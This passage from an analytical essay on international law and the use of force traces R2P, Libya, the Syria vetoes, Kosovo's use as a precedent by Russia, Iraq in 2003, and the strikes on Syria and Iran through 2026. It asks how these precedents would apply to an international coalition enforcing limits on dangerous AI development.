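He also denied that the new duty followed from the old one. The Charter already had rules for threats between states, but it contained almost nothing about atrocities inside a state, the gap ICISS had tried to fill. Crisis Group, the conflict-prevention organization that Evans led, likewise separated the two debates, treating force against weapons programmes as a question of self-defence. Evans feared that R2P would be "strangled at birth" if governments came to link it with preventive war.

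UN members never agreed to the duty to prevent. Later in April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups. It applies to all countries equally, as Evans wanted, and does not authorize force. Governments endorsed R2P at the 2005 Summit but, according to Ban's report, could not agree on any text about disarmament or the spread of such weapons.

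The proposal would need substantial changes before anyone could apply it to AI. Feinstein and Slaughter worried about rulers who might choose to use a weapon. An uncontrollable AI system could come from a well-meaning company in an open society, and a test based on the nature of the government would miss it. The proposal's practical exemption for major powers would also exclude China and the United States. Feinstein and Slaughter's argument for acting early applies better to AI, since undoing a dangerous programme is usually much harder than preventing one.

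### Libya and the vetoes on Syria

In March 2011 the Council authorized the kind of mission that R2P's supporters had hoped for. Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on Benghazi, the centre of a revolt against his rule, and he had reportedly threatened to storm the city that night. The Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya*, 2011). Acting under Chapter VII, it allowed states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians but excluded an occupation force (UN News, *Security Council authorizes 'all necessary measures' to protect civilians in Libya*).

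The air campaign stopped the advance on Benghazi within days. It then continued for seven months, mostly under NATO command, and helped the rebels take Tripoli in August and capture and kill Gaddafi in October. Supporters could argue that civilians would never be safe while he controlled an army. But several governments had let the resolution pass as a measure to protect civilians, and they saw it used to help one side win a civil war. ICISS's distinction between overthrowing a regime and disabling it did not help decide who was right.

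Russia and China acted on their objection on 4 October 2011, when they vetoed a European draft resolution on Syria, where President Bashar al-Assad's forces were killing protesters. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution Condemning Syria's Crackdown* (2011), the draft would have condemned "grave and systematic human rights violations" and warned of possible further measures. It did not authorize force. *Reading the Veto on Syria*, from the Indian research institute IDSA, notes that the two countries had let the Libya resolution pass but then blocked a weaker text.

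Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, told the Council that it could not consider Syria "separately from the Libyan experience" (quoted in Hauben, 2011). President Dmitry Medvedev defended the veto by saying that the sponsors had refused to add a clause excluding foreign military interference, and so had left open "a repetition of the Libyan scenario" (*Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria*, The Moscow Times, 2011).

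Libya was probably only part of the explanation. Syria bought Russian weapons and hosted a Russian naval base, and Russia and China had jointly vetoed resolutions on Myanmar in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, before the Libyan war. South Africa had less at stake in Syria, so its change of position is better evidence that Libya mattered. It voted for the Libya resolution, as SAnews reported, but Security Council Report's *S/PV.6627* lists it among the four abstentions on Syria, with Brazil, India and Lebanon. In February 2012, Russia and China vetoed another draft on Syria, which supported an Arab League peace plan, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012).

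Whatever his motives, Medvedev's demand for an explicit clause was not unreasonable, given that Belgium had argued in 1999 that force was implicitly authorized and NATO had read its Libyan mandate broadly. Russia or China would probably want the same clause in any resolution ordering inspections of an AI laboratory. A coalition that agreed to it might win the vote, but would give up the threat of force that Feinstein and Slaughter thought inspectors in a closed society might need.

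## How other states used the Kosovo precedent, 2003 to 2022

Russia condemned NATO's 1999 bombing as a breach of the UN Charter, but its leaders later cited Kosovo to defend their actions in Georgia and Ukraine. Critics of the bombing had predicted this kind of use, and the Independent International Commission on Kosovo had warned about the precedent. A precedent here means a past act that states cite to justify a later one, whether or not it has legal force.

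The objection that such precedents invite abuse combines three claims:

- States that want a war for other reasons will use the humanitarian argument as a pretext, meaning a stated justification that hides the real motive.
- Each breach weakens the ban on force for everyone, including states with no humanitarian case at all.
- Permanent members that fear implied mandates will veto resolutions earlier and more often.

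These claims need separate evidence. If a government lied about a massacre, but other states recognized the lie and condemned the war, the ban on force might not be weakened. A sincere rescue might weaken it more, because people would admire the rescue and want to repeat it.

### An old fear about pretexts

Lawyers have worried about pretexts for war for centuries. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (Goodman, 2006) traces the argument to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who in 1625 accepted war on behalf of another ruler's oppressed subjects. Grotius knew that greedy rulers used this excuse, but he thought that abuse of a right did not abolish it. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel replied in 1758 that Grotius had given ambitious rulers "numberless pretexts". The standard example is now Hitler, who justified his demands on Czechoslovakia by the alleged mistreatment of its German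 minority.

Chesterman (2000), in *Just War or Just Peace?*, finds no right of humanitarian intervention in the Charter or in custom, and argues that creating one would lead to more interventions in bad faith. He draws five conditions from other writers' proposals. They resemble the Danish Institute's criteria and also require the intervener to be disinterested. None of the nineteen incidents he considers meets all five. Even his three best cases, India in East Pakistan, Tanzania in Uganda and Vietnam in Cambodia, fail because the intervening states had interests of their own. A rule strict enough to exclude bad-faith interventions would therefore also exclude the ones people now admire most, and a looser rule would allow more interventions in bad faith.

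Chesterman also worries that governments acting in good faith might use such a right unwisely. Yugoslavia was the fourth country the United States had attacked from the air in eight months, after Sudan, Afghanistan and Iraq. He writes that the United States had consulted neither the Security Council nor other states before the earlier strikes, except possibly the United Kingdom.

His claim about bad faith is a prediction about what would happen if the law changed. It didn't, so later wars are only an indirect test of the prediction. They show how governments behaved when they could cite Kosovo as a political example but not as the basis for a legal right.

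### Iraq in 2003

The United States, Britain and a few allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 without a new Council resolution authorizing force. The US government said that resolutions going back to the 1991 Gulf War ceasefire already gave it permission. In an interview with Gwertzman (2003), *International Law Expert Says U.S. Should Delay Iraq Attack*, Anne-Marie Slaughter estimated that eight out of ten international lawyers would call the invasion a violation.

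Slaughter argued in early 2003 that the Iraq war could prove illegal but legitimate, meaning that other states might come to accept it. She set three tests: whether the coalition found weapons of mass destruction, whether Iraqis welcomed its soldiers, and whether the United States and Britain went back to the UN as quickly as possible after the fighting.

All three tests depend on what happens after an invasion, so a government deciding whether to invade could at best bet that the results would vindicate it. The test about the Iraqi public resembles a rule the lawyer Michael Levitin suggested in 1986, under which an invasion is lawful if people throw flowers at the soldiers and unlawful if they throw anything else. Chesterman calls that rule "charmingly simple" and "utterly unworkable".

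In 2004 Slaughter concluded that the invasion of Iraq had not fully met any of her tests and was both illegal and illegitimate. Searchers had found no weapons of mass destruction. Most Iraqis were glad to be rid of Saddam Hussein, but armed resistance was growing even before photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib became public. The US government returned to the UN in earnest only when it found it could not broker a political settlement alone.

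Slaughter compared the United States to police who present a "false warrant" for a search. Such a search stays wrong even if the officers find evidence of some other crime. This is a better standard than the tests she began with, because neither a warm welcome from the Iraqi public nor a prompt return to the UN would have made the warrant true.

The evidence used to justify invading Iraq was badly wrong. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. That claim rested largely on stories invented by an Iraqi defector in Germany. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion reported in 2004 that the country had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all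 their judgments about Iraqi weapons.

People still argue about whether the claim that Iraq had banned weapons was a mistake or a pretext. It could have been both, since officials may have believed it and still exaggerated the evidence for a war they wanted anyway. In March 2003, other governments had no reliable way to tell a mistake from a pretext. A coalition that relied on secret intelligence about an AI laboratory would ask other governments for the same kind of trust.

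Iraq is weaker evidence about humanitarian pretexts than people often assume. Leaders spoke about Saddam's cruelty, but *Iraq and the Use of Force*, a 2005 legal study, points out that the coalition did not use humanitarian intervention as a legal justification before the war. The study finds this notable because the doctrine had been gaining strength. In his advice of 7 March 2003, Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, considered the argument Britain had used over Kosovo and saw no reason to think it suited Iraq. The governments instead read permission into old Security Council resolutions, a method older than the Kosovo campaign.

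Kosovo did supply the phrase "illegal but legitimate". CounterPunch's *After Iraq Does the UN War Prevention System Have a Future* (July 2003) describes a "troublesome elasticity" in the phrase, but adds that the Commission had tried to limit this by placing a heavy burden of persuasion on the interveners. Slaughter, a serious international lawyer, illustrated the problem by stretching the Commission's verdict, within three years of its report, from stopping ethnic cleansing to removing weapons that a government might one day use.

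### Georgia, Crimea and two different precedents

When Russian leaders cite Kosovo, they may mean NATO's bombing in 1999 or Kosovo's declaration of independence in 2008. A government could consistently approve of one and reject the other, and neither justifies annexing territory.

On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgia's army attacked Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russia, which had peacekeepers there, drove the Georgians out and then advanced well into the rest of the country. President Dmitry Medvedev said he had a duty to protect the "lives and dignity" of Russian citizens. Russian officials accused Georgia of genocide and said 2,000 civilians had died, but Russian investigators later counted 162.

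A European Union fact-finding mission led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini reported in 2009. It blamed Georgia for starting the open fighting and accepted that Russia could defend its peacekeepers, but judged that much of the Russian campaign went far beyond defence. It found no basis for Russia's charge of genocide, but did find that Georgians had been victims of ethnic cleansing in South Ossetia. Most of the people in South Ossetia whom Russia called its citizens had recently been given Russian passports, and the mission did not think international law required anyone to recognize them as Russian.

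On 26 August Russia recognized South Ossetia and another breakaway region, Abkhazia, as independent states. Medvedev wrote in the *Financial Times* that, after Western governments had recognized Kosovo, there could not be "one rule for some and another rule for others". His argument relied on Kosovo's independence in 2008, not the 1999 bombing. He left out the nearly nine years of UN administration and the long, unsuccessful negotiation over Kosovo's status that came before independence. Russia recognized the two regions within three weeks of fighting a war over one of them.

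Russia used both force and secession in Crimea. In late February 2014, after protests in Kyiv had driven out Ukraine's president, soldiers without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. The new local authorities held a referendum on 16 March, and two days later Russia annexed the peninsula. President Vladimir Putin told the Russian parliament that Crimea had followed "the well-known Kosovo precedent". He also quoted the International Court's 2010 opinion that international law does not prohibit declarations of independence. *A Look Back at NATO's 1999 Kosovo Campaign* (Steinke 2015) notes that Putin also used the 1999 campaign to justify "protection" of Russian nationals.

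Putin left out facts that weakened his comparison with Kosovo. Nobody had killed Crimea's Russians or driven them from their homes in large numbers, so there was no emergency like the one in Kosovo. No NATO member had annexed any part of Yugoslavia. The soldiers in Crimea were Russian, as he later admitted. In the opinion he quoted, the Court also said that some earlier declarations of independence were illegal because they were connected with an unlawful use of force. It declined to say whether Kosovo had any right to secede.

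Putin had a fair point about Western governments, which insisted that Kosovo was unique. Kosovo would probably not have become independent without the bombing, so its independence also owed something to unlawful force. The best answer is that the Security Council, with Russia's vote, took responsibility for the province between the bombing and independence. This weakens Putin's comparison but doesn't make the bombing lawful.

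### Ukraine and the International Court

In February 2022 Putin gave a humanitarian reason for a full invasion of Ukraine. Russian-backed forces had been fighting Ukraine in the eastern Donbas region since 2014. According to the International Court of Justice's *Order of 16 March 2022*, he said on 21 February that people there were suffering a "horror and genocide, which almost 4 million people are facing". On 24 February he said that his "special military operation" was meant to protect people who had suffered eight years of abuse and genocide by the government in Kyiv. In the same speech he listed the bombing of Belgrade among the West's own violations.

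The war in the Donbas had harmed civilians. The UN human rights office counted about 3,400 civilian deaths there by the end of 2021, on both sides of the front line. Most of them occurred in the first two years, and only 25 in 2021, so the danger to civilians does not easily explain why Russia invaded in 2022. Genocide requires an intention to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, and nothing in these figures suggests one.

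Ukraine sued Russia at the International Court of Justice two days after the invasion began. Because Russia had not agreed to let the Court judge the war as a whole, Ukraine relied on the Genocide Convention, which lets any party bring a dispute about the treaty to the Court. It argued that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide and used the accusation to justify its attack. One of Ukraine's lawyers was Harold Koh, who has argued for a legal exception for humanitarian intervention.

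Russia did not attend the hearing but sent the Court a document presenting the operation as self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. Putin had given the public genocide as the reason for the operation, but Russia's lawyers dropped that reason before the Court. They denied that the Genocide Convention could justify any military operation and maintained that mentioning genocide in Putin's address was not the same as relying on the Convention.

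On 16 March the International Court of Justice found that it had no evidence to support the allegation of genocide. It also thought it "doubtful" that the Convention authorized one state to use force in another to prevent or punish genocide. A state that suspects genocide can turn to the UN or to the Court, and anything it does to prevent genocide must stay within international law. These findings were preliminary, but the Court considered them enough to protect Ukraine while the case continued. It voted thirteen to two to order Russia to suspend its military operations immediately (International Court of Justice, *The Court indicates provisional measures*, 2022). The Russian and Chinese judges dissented.

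Unlike in 1999, the Court was able to use a treaty as the basis for ordering Russia to halt its invasion. Newsday's *The UN's top court says it has jurisdiction* (2024) reports that Russia flouted the order.

The Genocide Convention covered much less of the dispute than Ukraine had hoped. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 2 February 2024* (2024), the Court accepted jurisdiction over Ukraine's request for a declaration that there is no credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide in the Donbas. It refused jurisdiction over the claim that Russia's invasion violated the Convention, because the Convention does not incorporate the general rules on the use of force. Even if Russia had lied about genocide to justify invading, the invasion would have violated rules outside the Convention, which the Court could not apply in this case.

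The result gives governments some protection against false pretexts for war. A government that a more powerful state accuses of genocide may be able to obtain a binding judgment that the accusation is false, although usually years too late to prevent a war. A government accused of building uncontrollable AI would not have this protection, because the Genocide Convention does not cover that accusation and there is no comparable treaty on AI.

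### Can a stated reason restrain a government?

Goodman argues that legalizing humanitarian intervention would be at least as likely to discourage wars with ulterior motives as to encourage them. He was arguing against most governments, many of which feared that states would use humanitarian claims as a pretext for war. He thinks those governments misunderstood what happens after a state chooses a pretext.

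Goodman's argument starts from the fact that governments almost always offer a justification for using force. If the law recognized a humanitarian exception, some governments that wanted war for other reasons would present their dispute as a humanitarian one. He cites research on conflicts between 1816 and 1992 in which territorial disputes between a major and a minor power had a probability of about 0.48 of leading to war, compared with 0.12 for disputes over another state's government and 0.09 for disputes over its foreign policy. Humanitarian disputes belong in or near the two groups with lower probabilities, so presenting a dispute this way might make war less likely.

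Goodman also argues that leaders can become bound by the reasons they give for a policy. Voters, officials and sometimes the leaders themselves come to believe the stated reason, and it becomes hard to abandon. Historians of empire have described how this trapped governments in expansion they could no longer control. Goodman thinks the same effect could also favour peace. A leader who has promised to stop a massacre will have trouble continuing the war for another purpose once the massacre has stopped. Kosovo gives this some support, since NATO accepted terms in June 1999 that dropped parts of the Rambouillet plan.

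Goodman acknowledges that the researchers had not designed their studies to test his argument and had classified Kosovo mainly as a dispute over foreign policy, and he calls his own inferences speculative. The figures also don't establish cause. Territorial disputes probably lead to war because people care so much about territory, and a government that wants a province still wants it when it talks about atrocities.

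Crimea fits poorly with Goodman's theory that a state's stated purpose limits its use of force, because Russia spoke of protecting people there and annexed it within three weeks. In 2022 Russia claimed to be protecting the Donbas, but its troops still marched on Kyiv. Georgia fits the theory better, because the Russian army halted short of the capital, Tbilisi, after five days, but French mediation and the risk of a wider war explain the halt just as well. Goodman's mechanism works best where voters and journalists can hold leaders to what they have said, and Putin had left them little power to do so.

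The Iraq war supports his argument somewhat more. Polls he cites found that only small minorities of Americans favoured invading to save Iraqis from Saddam, promote democracy or safeguard oil. A president with only the humanitarian argument would have struggled to win support for the war, but George W. Bush did not need it because he could argue that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

The main weakness in Goodman's proposal is that a new legal exception would add a justification without removing any of the old ones. Jane Stromseth, a law professor whom he quotes, objects that even an exception with criteria attached gives states determined to fight "another theory" to use. Goodman would need the humanitarian reason to displace reasons that are more likely to lead to war, but a government could use them together, as Russia did with claims of genocide and self-defence.

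The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks the danger is greatest among states too powerful for anyone to hold to account, which he considers "very likely" to use civilian protection as a pretext. No one can hold the United States or Russia to account, partly because both can veto Security Council resolutions.

### Would Russia have acted anyway?

Russia would probably have used force in Georgia and Ukraine without the Kosovo precedent. Moscow had sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, long before NATO intervened in Kosovo. In Crimea it wanted to keep its naval base at Sevastopol, and it had objected for years to Georgia and Ukraine moving closer to NATO. Its formal legal arguments hardly depended on Kosovo either. It claimed self-defence in Georgia in 2008 and in Ukraine in 2022, and in 2014 it produced a request for help from the Ukrainian president who had just fled.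 Since Russia still does not recognize Kosovo, Putin can't have regarded Kosovo's independence as a valid precedent. When he cited it, he was mostly accusing Western governments of hypocrisy.

The accusation could still have been useful to him. A precedent can make a war politically easier without causing it, by giving friendly governments an excuse to stay neutral and making critics look inconsistent. In Georgia, Russia had supported South Ossetia and Abkhazia since the early 1990s without recognizing them, then recognized both six months after Kosovo declared independence. The timing suggests that Kosovo may have influenced the recognition, but it is weak evidence of why Russia fought.

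These cases show that governments will make false humanitarian claims and that Russian leaders thought Kosovo was useful to cite. They cannot show that any of the wars would have been avoided without the Kosovo precedent. Each war had several other plausible causes, and the best evidence, records of what leaders expected the precedent to do for them, is mostly secret. Cases that would support Goodman are also mostly missing from the record, because historians rarely learn of wars that governments dropped for lack of a respectable reason. Chesterman's prediction remains plausible only in the sense that his critics can't refute it, since no state has yet had a legal right of humanitarian intervention to abuse.

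### The ban on force and the veto after Kosovo

Steinke concludes that the 1999 campaign had a "nominal if not negligible" effect on the law governing when states may go to war, and he regards it as still an exception. The General Assembly's votes on Ukraine support him, because they show that most governments did not think Kosovo had made Russia's use of force there acceptable. In March 2014 the Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions, and in March 2022 it condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions.

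But states can keep voting to uphold a rule that no longer restrains anyone. The Assembly never condemned the invasion of Iraq, and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have good reason to think the ban works differently for different states. It is hard to say how much of that belief comes from Kosovo. Goodman adds that a fair comparison has to include the damage to the ban when it protects a government that is massacring its people. The Commission thought that not intervening in Kosovo would also have weakened the UN, probably more than the bombing did.

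Chesterman explains how implied mandates could lead to earlier vetoes. Some writers had proposed that the Council should decide only whether a threat to the peace or a humanitarian catastrophe existed, and that states could then choose their own response. He thought that states that would have blocked a resolution authorizing force would instead block the finding that might trigger it, preventing the Council from making a statement of concern it could otherwise have made.

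Before the Iraq war, governments that feared a Security Council resolution would be used to justify force tried to prevent this through careful wording rather than a veto. In November 2002 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final chance to disarm. France, Russia and China voted for it on the understanding that it did not automatically authorize force, and the US ambassador told the Council that it had no "hidden triggers". Four months later the United States and Britain went to war and cited the resolution, along with older ones, as part of their legal authority. Governments that had relied on careful wording learned that it might not be enough to prevent such use.

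Russia and China continued to let the UN Security Council authorize force after Kosovo. In September 1999, three months after the bombing ended, they voted to send an Australian-led force to East Timor with Indonesia's consent, and they let the Libya resolution pass in 2011. They vetoed resolutions on Syria only after NATO had stretched the Libya mandate. This suggests that misusing the Council's authorization provokes vetoes more than acting without it. Russia's vetoes over Crimea in 2014 and Ukraine in 2022 are not evidence either way, because Russia was protecting itself from condemnation and would have cast them whatever NATO had done in Kosovo.

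## Strikes on weapons programmes without a mandate: Syria and Iran, 2017 to 2026

Russia used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government as well as itself, and the United States acted without the Council when it fired missiles at Syrian targets in April 2017 and April 2018 in response to chemical attacks. It also joined Israel in bombing Iran in June 2025, and again from February 2026, without the Council's authorization. Iran's nuclear programme was among the main targets. A strike on a dangerous AI project would be more like these attacks than like the Kosovo campaign, because the attackers wanted to destroy or deter a weapons capability, and Iran had not finished building the weapon they feared.

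### The missile strikes on Syria

On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed nearly eighty civilians in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Two days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. According to the Atlantic Council's *This is How the World is Reacting to the US Strikes* (2017), President Donald Trump said the strike served a "vital national security interest" in deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons. His administration never published a legal justification. It could hardly have claimed self-defence, since Syria had not attacked the United States.

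Lawyers and governments reacted very differently to the strike. Within a day, Julian Ku, an American law professor, compared their responses in Opinio Juris' *Almost Everyone Agrees that the U.S. Strikes Against Syria are Illegal* (2017). Nearly every expert who had commented thought the strike violated the UN Charter, with Harold Koh the notable exception. But Ku found only Russia and Iran condemning it vigorously. Turkey called it "positive" and Britain's defence secretary called it "wholly appropriate". China's foreign ministry appealed for calm when asked whether the strike was lawful. Another lawyer, Adil Haque, then asked Ku whether any government had said the strike was legal, adding that the closest he had seen was the word "proportionate".

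The strike did not deter Syria for long. On 7 April 2018 a gas attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held suburb of Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France hit three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Trump said he wanted "a strong deterrent" against producing, spreading and using such weapons. His defence secretary, James Mattis, called the operation a "one-time" shot (Atlantic Council's *World Reaction to Strikes on Syria*).

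The United States again gave no legal theory. Mattis said the allies had done what they believed was right under international law but named no rule that permitted the strikes. France said the strikes conformed to the Charter's "objectives and values", which is much easier to defend than saying they conformed to Article 2(4).

The American ambassador also told the Council that the allies had acted "not as revenge, not as punishment". She had a legal reason to say so, because modern international law forbids armed reprisals. Several friendly governments undermined her claim by praising the strikes as punishment. Colombia's president supported "actions to punish" the use of chemical weapons, a sentence his foreign ministry later removed from its website, and the Albanian, Japanese and Turkish governments also spoke of punishing the crime. The attackers and their supporters agreed that Syria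 deserved the strikes but disagreed about what gave anyone the right to carry them out.

### Britain's three conditions

Britain was the only one of the three to publish a full legal argument. On the day of the strikes the prime minister's office said that international law exceptionally permits humanitarian intervention, under three conditions:

1. Convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", shows extreme humanitarian distress on a large scale that needs immediate relief.
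2. It is objectively clear that no practicable alternative to force would save lives.
3. The force is necessary and proportionate to the relief of suffering, and strictly limited in time and scope to that aim.

The government had published much the same test in August 2013, shortly before the House of Commons refused to support an attack on Syria over an earlier use of sarin. The test is shorter than the Kosovo Commission's list and leaves out some of that list's protections. A single government could satisfy it, because it does not require several states to decide together. It also has no condition about trying to persuade the Council or about censure by the UN.

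On evidence, however, the British test is stricter than the Commission's, and it is doubtful that Britain met it. Russia denied that Syria was responsible. Switzerland, Algeria and Lebanon said the allies should have waited for an investigation, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons were only just arriving in Syria. The African Union wanted "incontrovertible evidence" from an independent body before any response. In January 2023, nearly five years after the strikes, the Organisation's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out the attack. Britain had apparently been right about the facts, but until then the international community had no finding that it could generally accept.

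Britain had a better case on alternatives to force. Four days before the strikes, Russia had vetoed an American proposal for a new body to establish who was using chemical weapons. But when the United States threatened to attack in 2013, Russia persuaded Syria to join the chemical weapons treaty, and inspectors then oversaw the destruction of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Syria evidently kept or rebuilt some capacity, but no missile strike on its programme destroyed nearly as much.

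Syria's civil war had killed hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all with conventional weapons. One night of missiles was narrow enough to satisfy the third condition, which limits the scope of force, but did very little to relieve "extreme humanitarian distress on a large scale". A campaign big enough to relieve it would have resembled those in Kosovo or Libya. Britain could reply that stopping one especially cruel weapon is worth doing by itself. That seems right morally, but it is a smaller aim than the one in Britain's legal test.

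Few governments have adopted the British view. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, calls the belief that custom permits unilateral humanitarian intervention an outlier. Even if more governments held the British view, it would not help a coalition enforcing limits on AI, because there is no distress to relieve before a catastrophe. Governments also disagree far more about the dangers of advanced AI than they did about sarin.

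### Votes and statements in 2018

Russia asked the Council on 14 April to condemn the strikes as aggression and demand that they stop. Russia, China and Bolivia voted in favour, eight members voted against, and four abstained. Russia's 1999 draft on Kosovo also won three votes, but twelve members opposed it, so the allies had somewhat less support this time.

The votes do not reliably show whether members thought the strikes were lawful. Ivory Coast voted against the Russian draft, then told the Council that force needs its authorization. Sweden voted against the draft because it found the text unbalanced, but agreed with the Secretary-General that states must act consistently with the Charter. Kazakhstan and Equatorial Guinea considered the strikes unlawful but abstained.

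A team of lawyers collected governments' own words in Just Security's *Mapping States' Reactions to the U.S. Strikes Against Syria of April 2018* (2018), sorting political support separately from legal opinion. Adding up their lists gives these totals:

| Reaction to the strikes of April 2018 | States |
|---|---|
| Supported them and clearly defended them as lawful | 1 |
| Supported them and hinted that they were lawful | 2 |
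| Supported them without defending their legality | 36 |
| Took no clear side | 23 |
| Condemned them without calling them illegal | 5 |
| Condemned them as illegal | 12 |
| **Total** | **79** |

Britain is the state in the top row, and France and the United States are the two that hinted. No government outside the attacking coalition defended the strikes as lawful. When asked about the strikes' legitimacy, Japan's foreign minister said Japan was not a party and was in no position to give a legal assessment.

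The 39 supporters make up half of the states in the table but only a fifth of the UN's members, and none of them is African. The team also classified statements generously. It usually counted "understanding" as support, and it counted Greece as a supporter for condemning chemical weapons and backing efforts to eradicate them. It classed Namibia and Austria as neutral, although Namibia said that unilateral action was "incompatible with the UN Charter" and Austria's foreign minister said that such strikes were in principle prohibited. More than twelve governments therefore probably thought the strikes illegal.

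Many of the remaining UN members may have said nothing. Just Security's *Mapping States' Reactions to the Syria Strikes of April 2018* (2018) reports that its team reviewed 133 states to find these 79 reactions.

### Iran in June 2025

The attacks on Iran began before Iran had a nuclear weapon. On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed nuclear and military sites and killed senior officers and scientists. On 22 June the United States attacked the nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, using bombs designed to reach deep underground. A ceasefire followed two days later.

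Iran posed a real danger but had not built a nuclear weapon. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had measured a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, and had just found Iran in breach of its obligations. American intelligence agencies believed that Iran could produce weapons-grade uranium within days, but that it was at least a year from fitting a warhead to a missile and had not decided to build a weapon. A coalition enforcing limits on AI would be unlikely to have evidence this good, because there is no agreed way to measure how close a laboratory is to losing control of a system.

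Israel told the Security Council that it had taken the "last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The United States said it was acting in collective self-defence of Israel, so its claim depended on Israel's. Xu (2025), in *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain*, rejects both claims because no Iranian attack was under way or about to begin. Iran's leaders had threatened to destroy Israel, but threats are not an armed attack. Iran had also fired missiles at Israel in 2024, but months of relative quiet had followed. Xu also points out that Britain, France and Germany could lawfully increase the pressure by restoring UN sanctions under the 2015 nuclear agreement, which they began to do in August 2025.

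After Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor in Iraq, in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. The United States explained its vote by saying that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" is not enough to justify force. The Council did not condemn the 2025 strikes on Iran, but this does not prove that its members had changed their minds, because the United States was now one of the attackers and could have vetoed any condemnation. When the Council met on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes, and six governments besides Iran's expressed doubts about their legality.

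### The war of 2026 and the American legal case

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on a much larger scale and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and neighbouring states, including some that had not taken part in the attack, and disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. ThePrint reports that a ceasefire paused the war on 8 April, but the wider conflict was still unresolved late in the year.

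D'Alessandra sorts the American government's changing explanations into protecting Iranian civilians, changing the regime and self-defence. Regime change is not a lawful reason for war. The humanitarian explanation had a factual basis, because Iranian forces had killed more than 7,000 people, and perhaps as many as 30,000, during protests that winter, and Trump had promised the protesters help. But the killing peaked about a month before the attack. By then American demands were mostly about the nuclear programme, and D'Alessandra thinks a mission to protect the protesters would have had a different timetable and different operations.

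The United States formally relied only on self-defence. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, set out the argument on 21 April in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He listed the operation's objectives as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production, navy and other security infrastructure, and ensuring that Iran never had nuclear weapons. He did not list protecting Iranians. Russia's lawyers had likewise dropped Putin's humanitarian reason for invading Ukraine when they had to make a formal case.

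Rubinstein's argument has these steps:

1. Iran and the armed groups it supports have attacked Americans since 1979, including well over a hundred attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. Iran also attacked Israel directly in 2024.
2. These attacks produced an armed conflict that was under way by June 2025 at the latest.
3. The ceasefire that month was only a pause for negotiations, because all sides kept preparing to fight.
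4. In a continuing conflict, a state need not show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.

He added that the war would pass the tests of necessity and proportionality anyway, and that he was not relying on imminence.

Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, replied in *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (Just Security, 2026), objecting mainly that Rubinstein confuses two bodies of law. The rules on how armies must fight apply as soon as there is an armed conflict, and capturing a single soldier can be enough to create one. These rules do not determine whether a state may start or resume a war. If they did, Finucane points out, Russia could have defended its 2022 invasion by saying that it had been fighting Ukraine since 2014.

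Finucane also disputes Rubinstein's account of the facts. Trump had announced the "Official END" of the war in June 2025, and the State Department later listed it among the wars he had ended. Rubinstein identified no Iranian attack on either country after that date. Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week, so diplomacy had not run out. Finally, the 2016 speech that Rubinstein quotes excuses a state from reassessing imminence before each strike, but not from showing that force is necessary.

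The objections are convincing, particularly the one about Ukraine. If an old conflict never quite ends, any state with a long-standing enemy could attack whenever it chose. A coalition enforcing limits on AI could rarely use the argument anyway, because the argument requires a history of armed attacks by the state hosting the laboratory.

Another defence of the war is more relevant to AI. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran*, published on a Duke University website, argues that imminence no longer depends mainly on time. On this view a government should also consider how destructive the attack would be, how probable it is, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Rubinstein similarly says in a footnote that the last effective opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack may come before the hostile state has the weapon. That is close to the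 "duty to prevent" that UN members never adopted.

Someone who believes that nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed could make the same "last window" argument for striking a data centre. But the argument assumes that the target intends to attack, and a reckless laboratory may not. It is also hard to know which window is the last. Israel used the phrase for June 2025, then appeared to rely on the same idea eight months later, even though the June strikes had, by most accounts, set back Iran's nuclear programme. If governments can't tell which opportunity is the last when they are watching known factories, they would find it harder with software.

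### "Illegal but legitimate" or self-preservation

Most international lawyers thought the 2026 attack was illegal. More than a hundred experts signed a letter calling it a "clear violation" of the Charter, according to UNHR (2026). Georgetown Law's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026) lists former government legal advisers and senior military lawyers among the signatories. Yet many governments, especially Western ones, reacted mildly or supported the operation.

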